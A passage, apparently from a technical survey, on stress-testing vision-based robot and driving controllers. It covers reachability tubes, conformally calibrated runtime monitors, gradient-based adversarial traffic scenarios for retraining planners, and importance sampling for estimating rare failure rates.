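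The volume of the tube fell by 20% overall. At Atlanta's airport, which had contributed no failure images, the average error of TaxiNet's estimates fell by 10% over 125 random runs. But the Atlanta tube shrank in one region and grew in another, which Chakraborty and colleagues describe as an example of catastrophic forgetting. With the retrained network, the aircraft still left the runway at a place where a second runway joins from the right, a layout that the added images didn't contain.

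The experiment shows that failure images can improve a controller, but not how much of the gain they caused, because Chakraborty and colleagues did not train a comparison network for the same length of time on additional ordinary images, and they report only one retrained network. The tube's volume gives every starting state the same weight. An aircraft rarely begins to taxi at the edge of the runway while pointing outwards, so a 20% smaller tube doesn't imply 20% fewer accidents.

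### A runtime monitor as the alternative

Engineers can add a second network that detects images likely to lead to a failure, rather than change the original network. When it detects one, a fallback controller takes over. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal built such a monitor for TaxiNet in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), and Chakraborty and colleagues later improved it.

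The tube provides the monitor's training labels, so nobody has to label images by hand. An image is labeled a failure if it was taken from a state inside the tube, and safe otherwise. The later monitor was trained on 240,000 images of three runways, taken in the morning and at night. It outputs a probability of failure for each new image, and engineers have to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm.

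Chakraborty and colleagues set this level with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a separate set of labelled examples to control the error rate. Suppose they want the monitor to catch at least 99.5% of failures. They take, say, 999 failure images that the monitor has never seen and rank them from the highest predicted probability to the lowest. They then set the alarm level at the probability of the 995th image. A new failure image from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 positions in this ranking, and in 995 of them it triggers the alarm. The guarantee is therefore

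P(alarm | failure) ≥ 1 − α

with α = 0.005 in this case. The left side is the monitor's recall, the share of failures that it catches. In the TaxiNet monitor, this procedure led to an alarm for any image with a predicted failure probability of 1.9% or more.

The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new failures come from the same source as the calibration images. A new airport or a different time of day violates this condition. In evening tests on the three familiar runways and two new ones, average recall was 99.2%, just short of the target, and at Newark in clear weather it was 98.1%. Adding images from the test conditions to the calibration set raised the average to 99.5%. Adding them requires labelled failures from the new runway, which means computing a tube there first.

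High recall also led to many false alarms. With the usual alarm level of 50%, the monitor classified 94.3% of test images correctly. With the calibrated level, this fell to 89.8%, and at San Francisco, one of the new runways, to about 71%. Most of the remaining misses were images from states near the tube's boundary, where a safe view and an unsafe one can look almost identical. The monitor also did badly on a test runway with yellow lines, which none of its training runways had.

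Chakraborty and colleagues tried two fallbacks. The first replaces TaxiNet's estimates with noisy position and heading readings, like those a GPS receiver might supply, and keeps the same steering rule. The second reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for every image that triggers an alarm. The second fallback shrank the tube from 25.75% of the state space to 14.83%, a reduction of 42%. Gupta and colleagues had reached 18.24% with the same fallback and an uncalibrated monitor.

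The 42% may overstate the benefit of slowing down. In the model used to compute the tubes, the aircraft's rate of turn doesn't depend on its speed, so a slower aircraft turns back within a shorter distance. A real aircraft that steers with its wheels follows roughly the same curve at any low speed. The tube also covers only ten seconds, but the system processes 25 images a second, so the aircraft takes 20 seconds to stop even with constant alarms. An aircraft that drifts slowly towards the edge can therefore count as safe because it hasn't reached the edge within ten seconds.

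For these reasons, the 42% for the monitor and the 20% for retraining don't show which remedy is better. Retraining requires access to the network's weights, the original training data and settings, and correct labels for the failure images, but the retrained controller runs as fast as before. The monitor works with a network that engineers cannot modify, but it needs a fallback that is safe whenever an alarm sounds, and it slowed the TaxiNet system from 33 to 25 images a second. Chakraborty and colleagues report no test of the two remedies together.

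### An indoor robot with five state variables

Chakraborty and Bansal also analysed a wheeled robot that crosses rooms to reach a goal. Its state consists of two position coordinates, its heading, its forward speed and its turning speed. A neural network takes a camera image, the two speeds and the goal, and outputs an intermediate point. A conventional planner then computes a smooth path to that point. The images came from a simulator built on scans of real buildings.

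The robot has to reach its goal and avoid collisions, so the calculation used a reach-avoid tube, the set of states from which it does both. Every state outside this set is a failure. Some failures happened close to furniture, where the proposed points were too imprecise and the robot clipped table corners and chair legs. The robot also tried to drive through gaps narrower than its body, and it ran into a glass door through which the floor was visible. In one corridor, the network proposed points inside a wall. When the researchers changed that wall's colour to match another wall, the proposed points moved back onto the floor.

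The grid had about 24 million points and the analysis took 6.5 days, six of them for rendering images and running the network. Simulating every point would have taken roughly 11,000 days, according to an extrapolation from ten runs. The grid was much coarser than TaxiNet's, with only 21 points each for the heading and the two speeds. Chakraborty and Bansal did not retrain this robot's controller, so TaxiNet is the only case in this line of work in which the failures found led to a new controller.

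### Limits of the computed tube

Both robots moved through static surroundings. In traffic, computing the tube would also require the position, heading and speed of every nearby vehicle, or about four more variables per vehicle. DeepReach has handled problems with ten variables, but those had known equations and no camera. With a vision-based controller, an image must also be rendered for every sampled state, and rendering already took most of the computation time for TaxiNet.

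The tube is only as accurate as the simulator. If X-Plane draws a marking too faintly, the tube omits a failure that a real aircraft would have. Chakraborty and colleagues name high-fidelity simulation as a key assumption and note that replacing it with real measurements would be expensive and sometimes impractical. The tube can also miss failures between the sampled points, which were 1.5 m apart along the runway in the first TaxiNet grid.

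A learned tube can also be wrong at the sampled points. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors make it hard to give any theoretical guarantee of safety. *ConDR* (2026) explains that the learned values are exact only if they satisfy the equation everywhere. Where the left-hand side is above zero, it pushes the learned value above the true one, so unsafe states can appear safe. For example, if the true value is −0.2 m and the network returns 0.1 m, the tube leaves out an unsafe state.

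Some newer methods try to prove that a learned value function is safe to use. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) searches for states that violate the safety conditions, trains on them and periodically attempts a proof with mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) similarly checks a trained network and fine-tunes it on the counterexamples. Chakraborty and colleagues applied no such check to TaxiNet's tubes, and even a proven tube would depend on the simulator's images.

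### Training for a partial guarantee

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) build reachability into training. They replace the simulator with a generator, a neural network g(s, z) that produces the camera image for a state s. The vector z represents everything else that affects the image, such as lighting and road texture. For the taxiing task, the generator was trained on 20,000 state-image pairs from X-Plane.

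The guarantee treats the two sources of variation differently, and for the image it covers the worst case. From each starting state, a verification program called α,β-CROWN computes bounds on the controller's commands over every possible z. The equations of motion turn these bounds into the set of states the robot could occupy one step later, and the process repeats for K steps. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the starting state passes. Because z can change at every step, the guarantee also covers lighting that changes during a run, which TaxiNet's tubes do not cover.

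For the starting state, the guarantee is statistical. If m of N randomly drawn starts pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new start is safe for K steps is at least

m/N − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

Ma and colleagues use 2,000 starts and δ = 0.05, so the square root is about 0.03. If 1,900 starts pass, the guaranteed probability is 92%. If all 2,000 pass, it is 97%, although a sharper formula for that case would give about 99.8%.

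Training begins with a controller that already drives well. The loss combines a term that preserves this performance with a safety term that penalises wide bounds on how far the robot could stray. The training program keeps a store of the starting states with the worst safety scores and fills part of every batch from it. Random states fill the rest and protect average performance, much as the original data did in TaxiNet's retraining. The number of steps K grows as training proceeds. The store changes as the controller improves, so the program searches for difficult states and retrains on them continuously instead of in separate rounds.

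Ma and colleagues tested the method on aircraft taxiing in X-Plane, on lane following in CARLA and with a small physical car, and on a simulated drone. It guaranteed higher probabilities of safety than three other safe-training methods, and its ordinary performance remained strong.

The guarantee assumes that for every real image, some z makes the generator produce a nearly identical one. Ma and colleagues checked this by searching for the z that best reproduced each image in a test set, and the average error was small when z had enough dimensions. A small average error does not rule out a rare view that the generator cannot produce, such as one with an unusual runway marking, and the proof does not cover how the controller reacts to such a view.

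Verification also limits image size. The three path-following tasks used greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, and the drone used 64 by 64. In the 2025 preprint by Ma, Wu and colleagues, even the generator for the smaller images had to be compressed into a simpler network to make verification computationally practical.

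## Using gradients to construct failures against a particular controller

A black-box search gets one number from each run, a score for how close the run came to failure. A gradient also gives the rate at which that score would change with each of the adversary's choices, so a search can adjust hundreds of choices at once to bring the run closer to failure. Computing the gradient requires a differentiable formula for every step from the adversary's choices to the score. When the controller uses a camera, those steps include rendering the camera image.

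### How a gradient steers another vehicle

Suppose the tested car will cross a junction in four seconds, and another car on its present course will then be 10 m short of the point of collision. The adversary sets the other car's acceleration every quarter of a second, which makes 16 choices. An extra 1 m/s² during the first quarter-second leaves the other car 0.25 m/s faster for the rest of the run, which shortens the gap by 0.97 m. The same increase during the last quarter-second shortens it by only 0.03 m. The change in the gap per unit of acceleration is the slope for that choice, and the 16 slopes together form the gradient. Gradient descent changes each acceleration in proportion to its slope, reruns the scenario and computes new slopes. Over repeated runs, the other car accelerates more, mostly at the start, until the two collide.

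Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the simulation. A black-box search would need at least one extra run per slope. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) sets a steering and a throttle value for each of up to four vehicles at each of 80 time steps, which gives up to 640 slopes.

An adversary that only minimised its distance to the tested car might drive across a pavement or through other traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues therefore minimise

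C = D + λ·A + γ·B

Here D is the average distance between the tested car and the closest adversary, A rises when two adversaries get too close to each other, and B rises when an adversary approaches the edge of the road. The weights λ and γ balance these terms. The vehicles follow the kinematic bicycle model, a few equations that compute motion from steering and acceleration. The model rules out impossible movements such as sideways jumps, and its derivatives are simple.

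### Why a camera blocks the gradient

The junction example held the tested car's course fixed. In a closed loop, the other car's acceleration also affects the tested car's path. Let x_t be the positions and speeds of all the vehicles at step t, w_k the adversary's choice at an earlier step k, and F the formula for the next state. With the image I = S(x) and the command u = π(I), as in the taxiing loop, the chain rule gives

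dx_{t+1}/dw_k = ( ∂F/∂x + ∂F/∂u · ∂π/∂I · ∂S/∂x ) · dx_t/dw_k

The first term in the brackets is the effect of motion alone, since a faster car travels further in the same time. The second term is the tested car's reaction. The other car's new position changes the image, which changes the command and therefore where the tested car goes. The factor ∂S/∂x is how much each pixel changes when a vehicle moves, and most simulators cannot provide it.

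Photorealistic driving simulators do not provide derivatives of the images they produce. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) write in *UNDREAM* that researchers have therefore had to design attacks without including the simulated environment. Their software connects a differentiable renderer to a photorealistic simulator.

Object edges make gradients less useful, even in a renderer designed to compute them. If a white van moves by a centimetre, most pixels keep their colour and a few along its outline flip from white to road grey. The derivative of a pixel's colour with respect to the van's position is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the flip, so it gives little information about the effect of a larger movement.

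An early way round this was to approximate image rendering for one simple kind of change. *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Boloor and colleagues, 2020) attacked a camera-based controller in CARLA with rectangles on the road surface. It replaced the simulator's drawing of the rectangles with a differentiable approximation, and optimised over several possible paths at once because the car corrects its own errors. This worked much better than Bayesian optimisation, but it covers flat markings and not moving vehicles.

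### Searching without the renderer's gradient

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) avoided the problem by using a black-box search. It altered the paths of vehicles in recorded traffic and edited the laser scans to match, removing each vehicle from its old position and inserting it at the new one with the right shadows. It then ran the whole driving system on the edited scans. Bayesian optimisation caused collisions in 28.5% of scenes with 75 trials per scene, while a method that estimates the gradient from repeated trials caused them in 19.1% with 400. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a score that changes unevenly with the adversary's path.

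Each altered path had to stay clear of the path that the human driver had taken, so the recorded path remained safe and could serve as the training label. Retraining a driving system called P3 on the altered scenes lowered its collision rate on such scenes from 32.0% to 17.7%. Training on difficult real scenes instead lowered it to 21.1%, so training on harder scenes of any kind may explain most of the gain. The test was also open-loop. Each system produced a five-second plan from one second of laser data, and the plan was then carried out without letting the system react again.

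*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes STRIVE, a system that uses gradients. A neural network trained on nuScenes traffic represents each vehicle's future by a short vector and turns the vectors of all the vehicles into paths. It also gives the probability of each vector, so a search can stay close to normal traffic. The search minimises the distance between the tested car and another vehicle, plus a penalty for improbable vectors. The penalty is weaker for whichever vehicle is closest to a collision, because the traffic data contained no collisions and a full penalty would have kept the search from producing them.

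The tested planner followed hand-written rules and had no usable derivatives. Rempe and colleagues therefore gave it a vector in the traffic network too, and kept adjusting this vector until the network's path for the planner matched the real one. The gradient passed through this imitation, which ended up at most 1.23 m from the real planner's position on average. The planner collided in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% before alteration. A second optimisation searched for a path that would have avoided each collision. It found one in 86.8% of cases, and the researchers discarded the rest as unsolvable.

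This planner had no network to retrain, so improving it meant choosing better settings, such as its maximum acceleration. Tuning on a mixture of ordinary and altered scenes cut the collision rate on new altered scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it on ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. With a second group of settings for dangerous moments, and a small network to decide when to use it, the rates were 54.3% on new altered scenes and 4.6% on ordinary ones. Many of the remaining collisions were head-on or from behind, and no setting would have prevented them because the planner could not change lanes.

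*KING* (Hanselmann et al.) drops the reaction term from the chain rule, so the backward calculation ignores how the tested car reacts to the adversary. The car still reacts, because every iteration runs the real controller on newly rendered observations. If it brakes to avoid the adversary, the next iteration starts from the path with braking and moves the adversary towards it.

Hanselmann and colleagues first tested a controller that receives a top-down map of the traffic instead of camera images. Given 180 seconds of computing per route, *KING* found a collision on 82.5% of routes. The best black-box method reached 68.3% and random search 66.7%. Everything in this setup was differentiable, so they could also try the complete gradient, which succeeded on 75.8%. Each iteration took 3.3 seconds instead of 1.9, so it completed fewer of them. They suspect that the reaction term will matter more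 once controllers become harder to attack.

The next attack was on TransFuser, a controller that uses a camera and a laser scanner. CARLA's ordinary graphics engine supplied the images, and TransFuser collided in at least 80% of the scenarios. Even a rule-based driver with perfect information could not solve about 20% of the scenarios for each of the two controllers.

The retraining experiment covered only the controller with the top-down map. The rule-based driver supplied safe paths for about 300 solvable scenarios, of which 20% were held back for testing. The held-back scenarios had been chosen because the original controller crashed in all of them. The controller crashed in 57% of them after further training on ordinary data alone, and in 29% after training that included the attack scenarios. Even without attack data, retraining prevented nearly half the crashes, since the adversary's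 path was fixed and a slightly different driving style was often enough to avoid it.

The more convincing test used hand-designed scenarios at busy junctions, where further ordinary training did not help:

| Further training | Collision rate at junctions | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary data | 19.5% | 95.7% |
| Attack scenarios | 6.1% | 91.9% |
| Both | 8.1% | 94.4% |

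The rule-based driver itself collided on 3.7% of these routes. Training on attack scenarios alone gave the fewest collisions, but the mixture gave the best overall driving score.

### Differentiating the renderer as well

*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) keeps the complete chain rule by using its own differentiable simulator and basic renderer. This extends the method in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) to robots with cameras. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the controller's weights θ, so *RADIUM* can use it to repair the controller without labels.

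Plain gradient descent tends to return one failure, so Dawson and colleagues draw samples instead of seeking the single worst case. Let J(θ, w) be the cost of a run in conditions w, and let J* be the cost that counts as a failure. The search draws conditions with a probability proportional to

p(w) · exp( −[J* − J(θ, w)]₊ )

where [·]₊ is approximately the positive part of the quantity inside. Conditions that cause a failure keep roughly their natural likelihood p(w), and safe ones lose weight the further they are from failing. A run that falls short of the threshold by 2, for example, keeps about 14% of its weight. The repair step draws new weights θ in the same way. It favours controllers that are close to the original and have low costs on the current failures. The two steps alternate, so the algorithm looks for new failures after every repair.

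Each sampling step moves along the gradient, adds random noise and then applies a test that can reject the move. This test matters on the camera tasks, where ordinary gradient descent did no better than a black-box method, possibly because the gradients became erratic when one vehicle hid another. *RADIUM* can reject the large jumps that such gradients cause. Its gradient-free version also produced low failure rates on these tasks, and the gradient version did better on only some of them. Computing gradients made the driving and drone simulations 2.5 to 5 times slower.

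For a one-tenth-scale car that overtakes other vehicles, the repair lowered the failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6% over 1,000 simulated runs. On the physical car, the rate fell from 25% (5 of 20 runs) to 5% (1 of 20), which Dawson and colleagues describe as five times safer. If the two controllers were equally safe, a difference at least this large in favour of the repaired one would still occur about one time in eleven. The simulated result is statistically stronger, but the simulation used simple computer graphics. Dawson and colleagues could not use CARLA because it provides no gradients, and they list the need for a differentiable simulator as a limitation of the method.

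### Collisions with a vehicle that the planner had detected

For planners trained on real city footage, the images have to look real, and the networks that generate such video are slow. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) used one called MagicDriveV2, which takes about 1.4 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) to generate a scene of 5.4 seconds of video from six cameras. Even a search without gradients would need about 60 scenes per attack, or roughly 4,300 GPU-hours for 50 attacks. *KING*'s shortcut does not help, because it still renders new images at every iteration.

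They avoided rendering during the search by first asking which part of the planner was failing. They ran two end-to-end planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, on the closed-loop NeuroNCAP benchmark and sorted the runs by whether the planner had detected the threatening vehicle. A vehicle counted as detected if the planner's own detections covered it at least half the time while it was 5 to 35 m away. The results for DiffusionDrive were as follows:

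| | Collision | No collision |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detected | 27.8% of runs | 65.3% |
| Vehicle missed | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle in 95.9% of collisions (27.8 of every 29.0), and SparseDrive in 95.8%. The share stayed between 89% and 98% for both planners when the threshold for counting the vehicle as detected ranged from 30% to 70%. Ljungbergh and colleagues had seen the same pattern in UniAD and VAD when they introduced the benchmark.

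Seyam and colleagues conclude that the planners' weakness lies in planning, so they retrained only the planning head, the last part of the network, which turns the perception layers' output into a path. They left the perception layers unchanged, which also preserves the planners' ability to detect vehicles.

The evidence for this conclusion is good but incomplete. A planner may place a box around an oncoming car and still misjudge its speed, and the detection figure would not show the error. The planning head also reads an internal numerical summary of the scene, which may leave out something that the boxes include. Seyam and colleagues show that retraining the planning head is enough for a large improvement, but they report no run in which they retrained the perception layers too, so another choice of layers might do better.

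### A surrogate with the planner's own planning head

If perception usually works, a search can skip it and give the planning head the true positions of the vehicles. The planning head cannot read positions, however, because it was trained on the perception layers' summary. Seyam and colleagues trained a small network, the adapter, to translate. Their surrogate is

π̂(b) = f_head( A(b) )

Here b is the true scene seen from above, with the vehicles and their recent motion, the lanes, the car's own speed and its navigation command. A is the adapter, and f_head is a frozen copy of the planner's planning head. The adapter has 0.83 million weights, compared with 86 million for SparseDrive and 92 million for DiffusionDrive.

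To train the adapter, they ran each planner on nuScenes recordings and stored two things for every moment: the summary c that its perception layers produced and the path τ that it planned. The training loss is

‖A(b) − c‖² + 0.1 · ‖π̂(b) − τ‖²

The first part makes the adapter's output resemble the real summary, and the second makes the resulting path resemble the real path. DiffusionDrive scores several candidate paths and follows the one with the highest score. Because this choice can change abruptly, the surrogate uses a softened version of it.

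The surrogate restores the reaction term that *KING* leaves out, with little extra computation, because the gradient no longer includes ∂S/∂x. *STRIVE* also used a surrogate for its planner, but it was a general traffic model adjusted to match the planner. Here the gradient passes through the same weights that the real planner uses to make its decisions.

On 5,119 ordinary nuScenes samples, the surrogate's paths differed from the planner's by about as much as the planner's differed from the human driver's. The ratio was 1.02 for SparseDrive and 1.12 for DiffusionDrive. The more important test is whether the surrogate's collisions are real:

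| | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in which the planner collides | 1.60% | 1.33% |
| Precision: predicted collisions that were real | 60% | 67% |
| Recall: real collisions that it predicted | 57% | 54% |

Planned paths rarely hit another vehicle in ordinary traffic, so a precision of 60% is 38 times what random guessing would achieve. Because recall is low, a search through the surrogate misses many weaknesses. These percentages are based on only about 80 real collisions for SparseDrive and 70 for DiffusionDrive.

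### Building the attacks and the escapes

Each attack starts from a recorded nuScenes scene and uses 40 gradient steps to change the steering and acceleration of one vehicle. The collision term draws this vehicle towards the surrogate's planned path, and a timing term makes both cars reach the same point at the same moment. Other terms keep the vehicle on the road, away from other traffic and within realistic limits.

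Seyam and colleagues searched for varied failures by running the optimisation inside MAP-Elites, which keeps the best attack for each cell of a grid. Their grid divides the angle of approach and the time gap at contact into five intervals each. For each scene, they ran up to 60 optimisations and kept only the attack that came closest to the tested car. The grid therefore widens the search within a scene, but the variety of the final 50 attacks depends on the starting scenes.

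The next step is to find the correct response. With the attacker's path fixed, a geometric solver looks for the path that takes the tested car furthest from the attacker while keeping it on the road, clear of other vehicles and on its route. If no path keeps 4 m of clearance after an assumed reaction delay of one second, the method discards the scene as unavoidable. It discarded 15% of the attacks this way. For the rest, the path with the largest clearance becomes the training label. The solver often finds several good responses, such as braking, swerving or accelerating past the attacker, but training uses only one.

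Seyam and colleagues rendered the 50 surviving scenes for each planner only after the search. The search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner and the rendering took 70. They repeated the 50 scenes eight times and mixed them with ordinary nuScenes data, so these scenes made up 13.6% of the training samples.

When the original planners were first run on the rendered scenes, SparseDrive collided with the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. The other attacks had worked on the surrogate but not on the real planner. They still provide a useful label, because the solved path may keep a larger distance than the planner did.

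### Collision rates after retraining

Seyam and colleagues compared their scenes with three other ways of producing 50 training scenes, using the same renderer and the same training procedure. The recovery scenes contain no attacker. They move the tested car off its course and show it how to return. The scripted scenes place a stationary or oncoming vehicle in the car's way. The scenes in the style of Challenger, an existing generator, contain a vehicle that passes close to the path of the recorded car without hitting it, and the recorded path serves as the label. The collision rates on NeuroNCAP, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, were:

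| Added scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None (released planner) | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery | 23.8% ± 2.5 | 34.7% ± 3.7 |
| Scripted | 17.9% ± 1.0 | 34.3% ± 1.5 |
| Challenger-style | 19.1% ± 0.9 | 38.8% ± 4.5 |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same planner | 12.2% ± 0.8 | 19.2% ± 4.6 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. Training on attacks against the same planner cut the collision rate by more than half for SparseDrive and by almost half for DiffusionDrive, and every training run improved on the released planner. The comparison lacks a planner given the same amount of further training on ordinary data alone. In the *KING* experiment, such training accounted for part of the improvement. The recovery scenes come closest to this missing control, and training on them helped only slightly.

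Most of the gain came in scenarios with vehicles crossing from the side, where both planners improved by about 1.5 points on the benchmark's 0-to-5 scale. Oncoming vehicles remained the hardest case. For SparseDrive, the scripted and Challenger-style scenes both led to better scores in that case than the targeted attacks did.

Ordinary driving changed little after retraining. In open-loop tests on nuScenes, collisions stayed below 0.1% for both planners, and the average distance from the human driver's path grew by 6 cm for SparseDrive and by less than 1 cm for DiffusionDrive. Challenger's own open-loop test gave a misleading ranking, because DiffusionDrive had its lowest collision rate there after training on the Challenger-style scenes, which did not help it in closed loop.

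The scripted scenes also had a different kind of label, from a program that refines paths proposed by a learned driving model. This could have favoured the targeted attacks. Seyam and colleagues separated the two effects by giving DiffusionDrive the same scripted scenes with three different labels:

| Label on the scripted scenes | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Learned driving model | 34.3% |
| Always brake as hard as possible | 33.1% |
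| Solved escape | 30.8% |

The better label accounts for about 3.5 points of the 15-point difference between the scripted scenes and the targeted attacks, and the attacks account for most of the rest. The solved escape was only slightly better than always braking, which usually works when there is one attacker and no cross traffic. The ranking of these three labels is uncertain because DiffusionDrive's results varied so much between training runs.

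### Whether attacks carry over to another planner

If the surrogate's gradients reflect the weaknesses of one planner, training on its attacks should help that planner more than another. The last two rows of the main results support this. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive each did best when trained on the attacks against that same planner. If one set of scenes had been better training material in general, both planners would have done best with the same set.

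The size of the effect differs greatly between the two planners. DiffusionDrive improved by 18.3 points when trained on its own attacks, but by only 6.7 when trained on SparseDrive's. SparseDrive improved by 15.8 points with its own attacks and by 12.3 with DiffusionDrive's, which is more than with any of the three general methods. Seyam and colleagues write that the gain comes from targeting the specific planner. This holds for most of DiffusionDrive's gain, but SparseDrive kept about three-quarters of its gain when trained on the other planner's attacks. The three training runs all used the same 50 attacks per planner, so they don't show how much the result would vary with a new search.

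*AdvSim* had earlier reported a similar pattern when using attacks for testing instead of training. P3 collided in 32.0% of the scenes built against it, but in only 13.1% of those built against another system, PLT. The pattern did not hold for the imitation-trained system, which did slightly worse on scenes built against P3 than on scenes built against itself.

The attacks on the two planners also differ. Those on DiffusionDrive are mostly cut-ins, in which a vehicle moves into the lane just ahead, and almost none are head-on. Those on SparseDrive include cut-ins, head-on approaches and sudden braking by a vehicle in front. Seyam and colleagues interpret the many cut-ins as a weakness of DiffusionDrive. They may well be right, but the attacks found do not show all of its weaknesses. DiffusionDrive crashed in 57% of NeuroNCAP's frontal runs, yet the search found almost no head-on attacks against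 it. The surrogate's low recall may be one reason.

### Limits of the evidence

Two planners are too few to show how much targeting usually matters, especially since their results differed so much. Both were trained on nuScenes, and the video generator works only with planners of this kind. NeuroNCAP, the only closed-loop simulator in the study, is also built from nuScenes recordings, although from different drives than the training scenes. Its images come from a different kind of renderer than the training scenes, so the planners probably did not merely adapt to one renderer's style.

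Every training scene has a single attacking vehicle, and NeuroNCAP also tests the car against one vehicle at a time. The improvement may therefore not extend to situations where avoiding one vehicle means hitting another. Neither the attacks nor the benchmark's threats include pedestrians or cyclists, who can change direction faster than a car and need a different motion model.

Seyam and colleagues also completed the cycle only once. They do not report building a new surrogate of the retrained planners or running a second search, so it is unknown how easily new attacks would defeat those planners.

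## Sampling failures by how likely they are

A search that only minimizes a safety score tends to end at the worst failure, however unlikely it is. For example, an oncoming car that crosses two lanes at the last moment may cause the most violent crash in the simulator, while heavy rain causes far more crashes in a year of driving. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) argues that engineers should prioritize the less exotic but more frequent failures. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) adds that showing some failure exists is trivial in a setting such as city driving, so the useful quantity is how often failures happen.

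Adaptive stress testing looks for the single most likely failure, but a thousand slightly less likely ones can together be far more common, so an estimate of the failure rate has to include all failures.

### The cost of plain simulation

If ρ(w) is the safety score of a run in conditions w, and a score of zero or less means failure, the failure probability under the model p(w) of normal conditions is

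P = E_p[ 1{ρ(w) ≤ 0} ]

Here 1{…} counts the failed runs, and E_p is the average over conditions drawn from p. Plain simulation, also called Monte Carlo sampling, draws N sets of conditions from p, runs them and reports the share that failed. The standard error of this share, relative to P itself, is

√( (1 − P) / (N·P) )

Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about a million runs. A million runs produce about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about √100 = 10 from one experiment to the next. At ten seconds per run, the million runs take one computer 116 days. Reducing the error to 1% would take 100 million runs. The estimate also has to be redone after the controller is retrained.

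### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the conditions from a different distribution q, the proposal, in which dangerous conditions are more common. It then corrects for the change. Multiplying and dividing by q(w) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ p(w)·1{fail} = Σ q(w) · [p(w)/q(w)] · 1{fail}

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q, in which each failure counts p(w)/q(w) instead of 1. This ratio is the weight of the run. Suppose a controller fails only in two conditions:

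| Condition | Natural share p | Failure rate | Share in the test q | Weight p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 0.001 | 8% | 0.4 | 0.0025 |
| Low sun shines into the camera | 0.0001 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.00025 |
| Everything else | 0.9989 | 0% | 0.2 | 4.99 |

The true failure probability is 0.001 × 0.08 + 0.0001 × 0.2, or 1 in 10,000. In 1,000 runs from q, the tester expects 32 braking failures and 80 sun failures. This raw failure rate of 11.2% is over a thousand times too high. Weighting each braking failure by 0.0025 and each sun failure by 0.00025 gives a total of 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 runs gives the true probability of 1 in 10,000. About 2,000 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%, compared with a million for plain simulation.

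A poor proposal can give a wrong estimate that looks precise. The average over many experiments is still correct, but a tester usually runs only one. Suppose the tester suspects only the sun and puts it in 90% of the runs, while hard braking keeps its natural share of 0.001. In 1,000 runs, the tester expects 180 sun failures but only 0.08 braking failures. About 92% of such experiments contain no braking failure. They give an estimate of about 2 in 100,000, which is about a fifth of the true value, with an apparent error of only 7%. In most of the others, a single braking failure with a weight of 1 raises the estimate to about ten times the true value.

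If q never samples hard braking, more runs will not correct the estimate. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) therefore note in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* that a test biased towards critical cases must still include some that look obviously safe.

The ideal proposal contains only failures, in their natural proportions:

p*(w) = p(w)·1{fail} / P

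In the example, 80% of this proposal's runs are braking failures and 20% are sun failures. Every run has the weight P, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct the proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown P. The methods below are all attempts to approximate it.

This becomes harder as w gets longer, because the weight of a run is the product of one factor per disturbance. If each of 100 independent disturbances raises the average squared weight by 10%, together they raise it by a factor of almost 14,000. A few runs with huge weights then dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give this as the reason most tests based on importance sampling cover only short stretches of driving with few other vehicles.

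### The cross-entropy method on a simulated highway

The cross-entropy method can learn a proposal for importance sampling. The rounds work as in the search version, except that the algorithm weights each kept run by p(w)/q(w) when it fits the next distribution. This moves the distribution towards p* instead of towards the most extreme failures. After the last round, the tester draws new runs from the learned distribution and computes the weighted average.

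O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied this to a whole driving system in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They recreated a 2 km stretch of the I-80 highway in California and placed the tested car among five others. For p(w), they trained neural networks to imitate human drivers in recordings of real traffic, and varied the networks' weights to get a range of driving styles. w consisted of these weights and the starting positions and speeds, about 500 numbers in total. The safety score was the lowest time to collision during the run, roughly the time until two vehicles would touch if neither changed course.

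For a network that drove from camera images and laser scans, the learned proposal produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. For a network that relied mainly on a laser scanner, it produced 3 to 10 times as many and reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2 to 16. Halving the variance halves the number of runs needed for the same precision. The proposal placed the other vehicles so that they boxed in the tested car, and made the vehicles behind it 20% faster.

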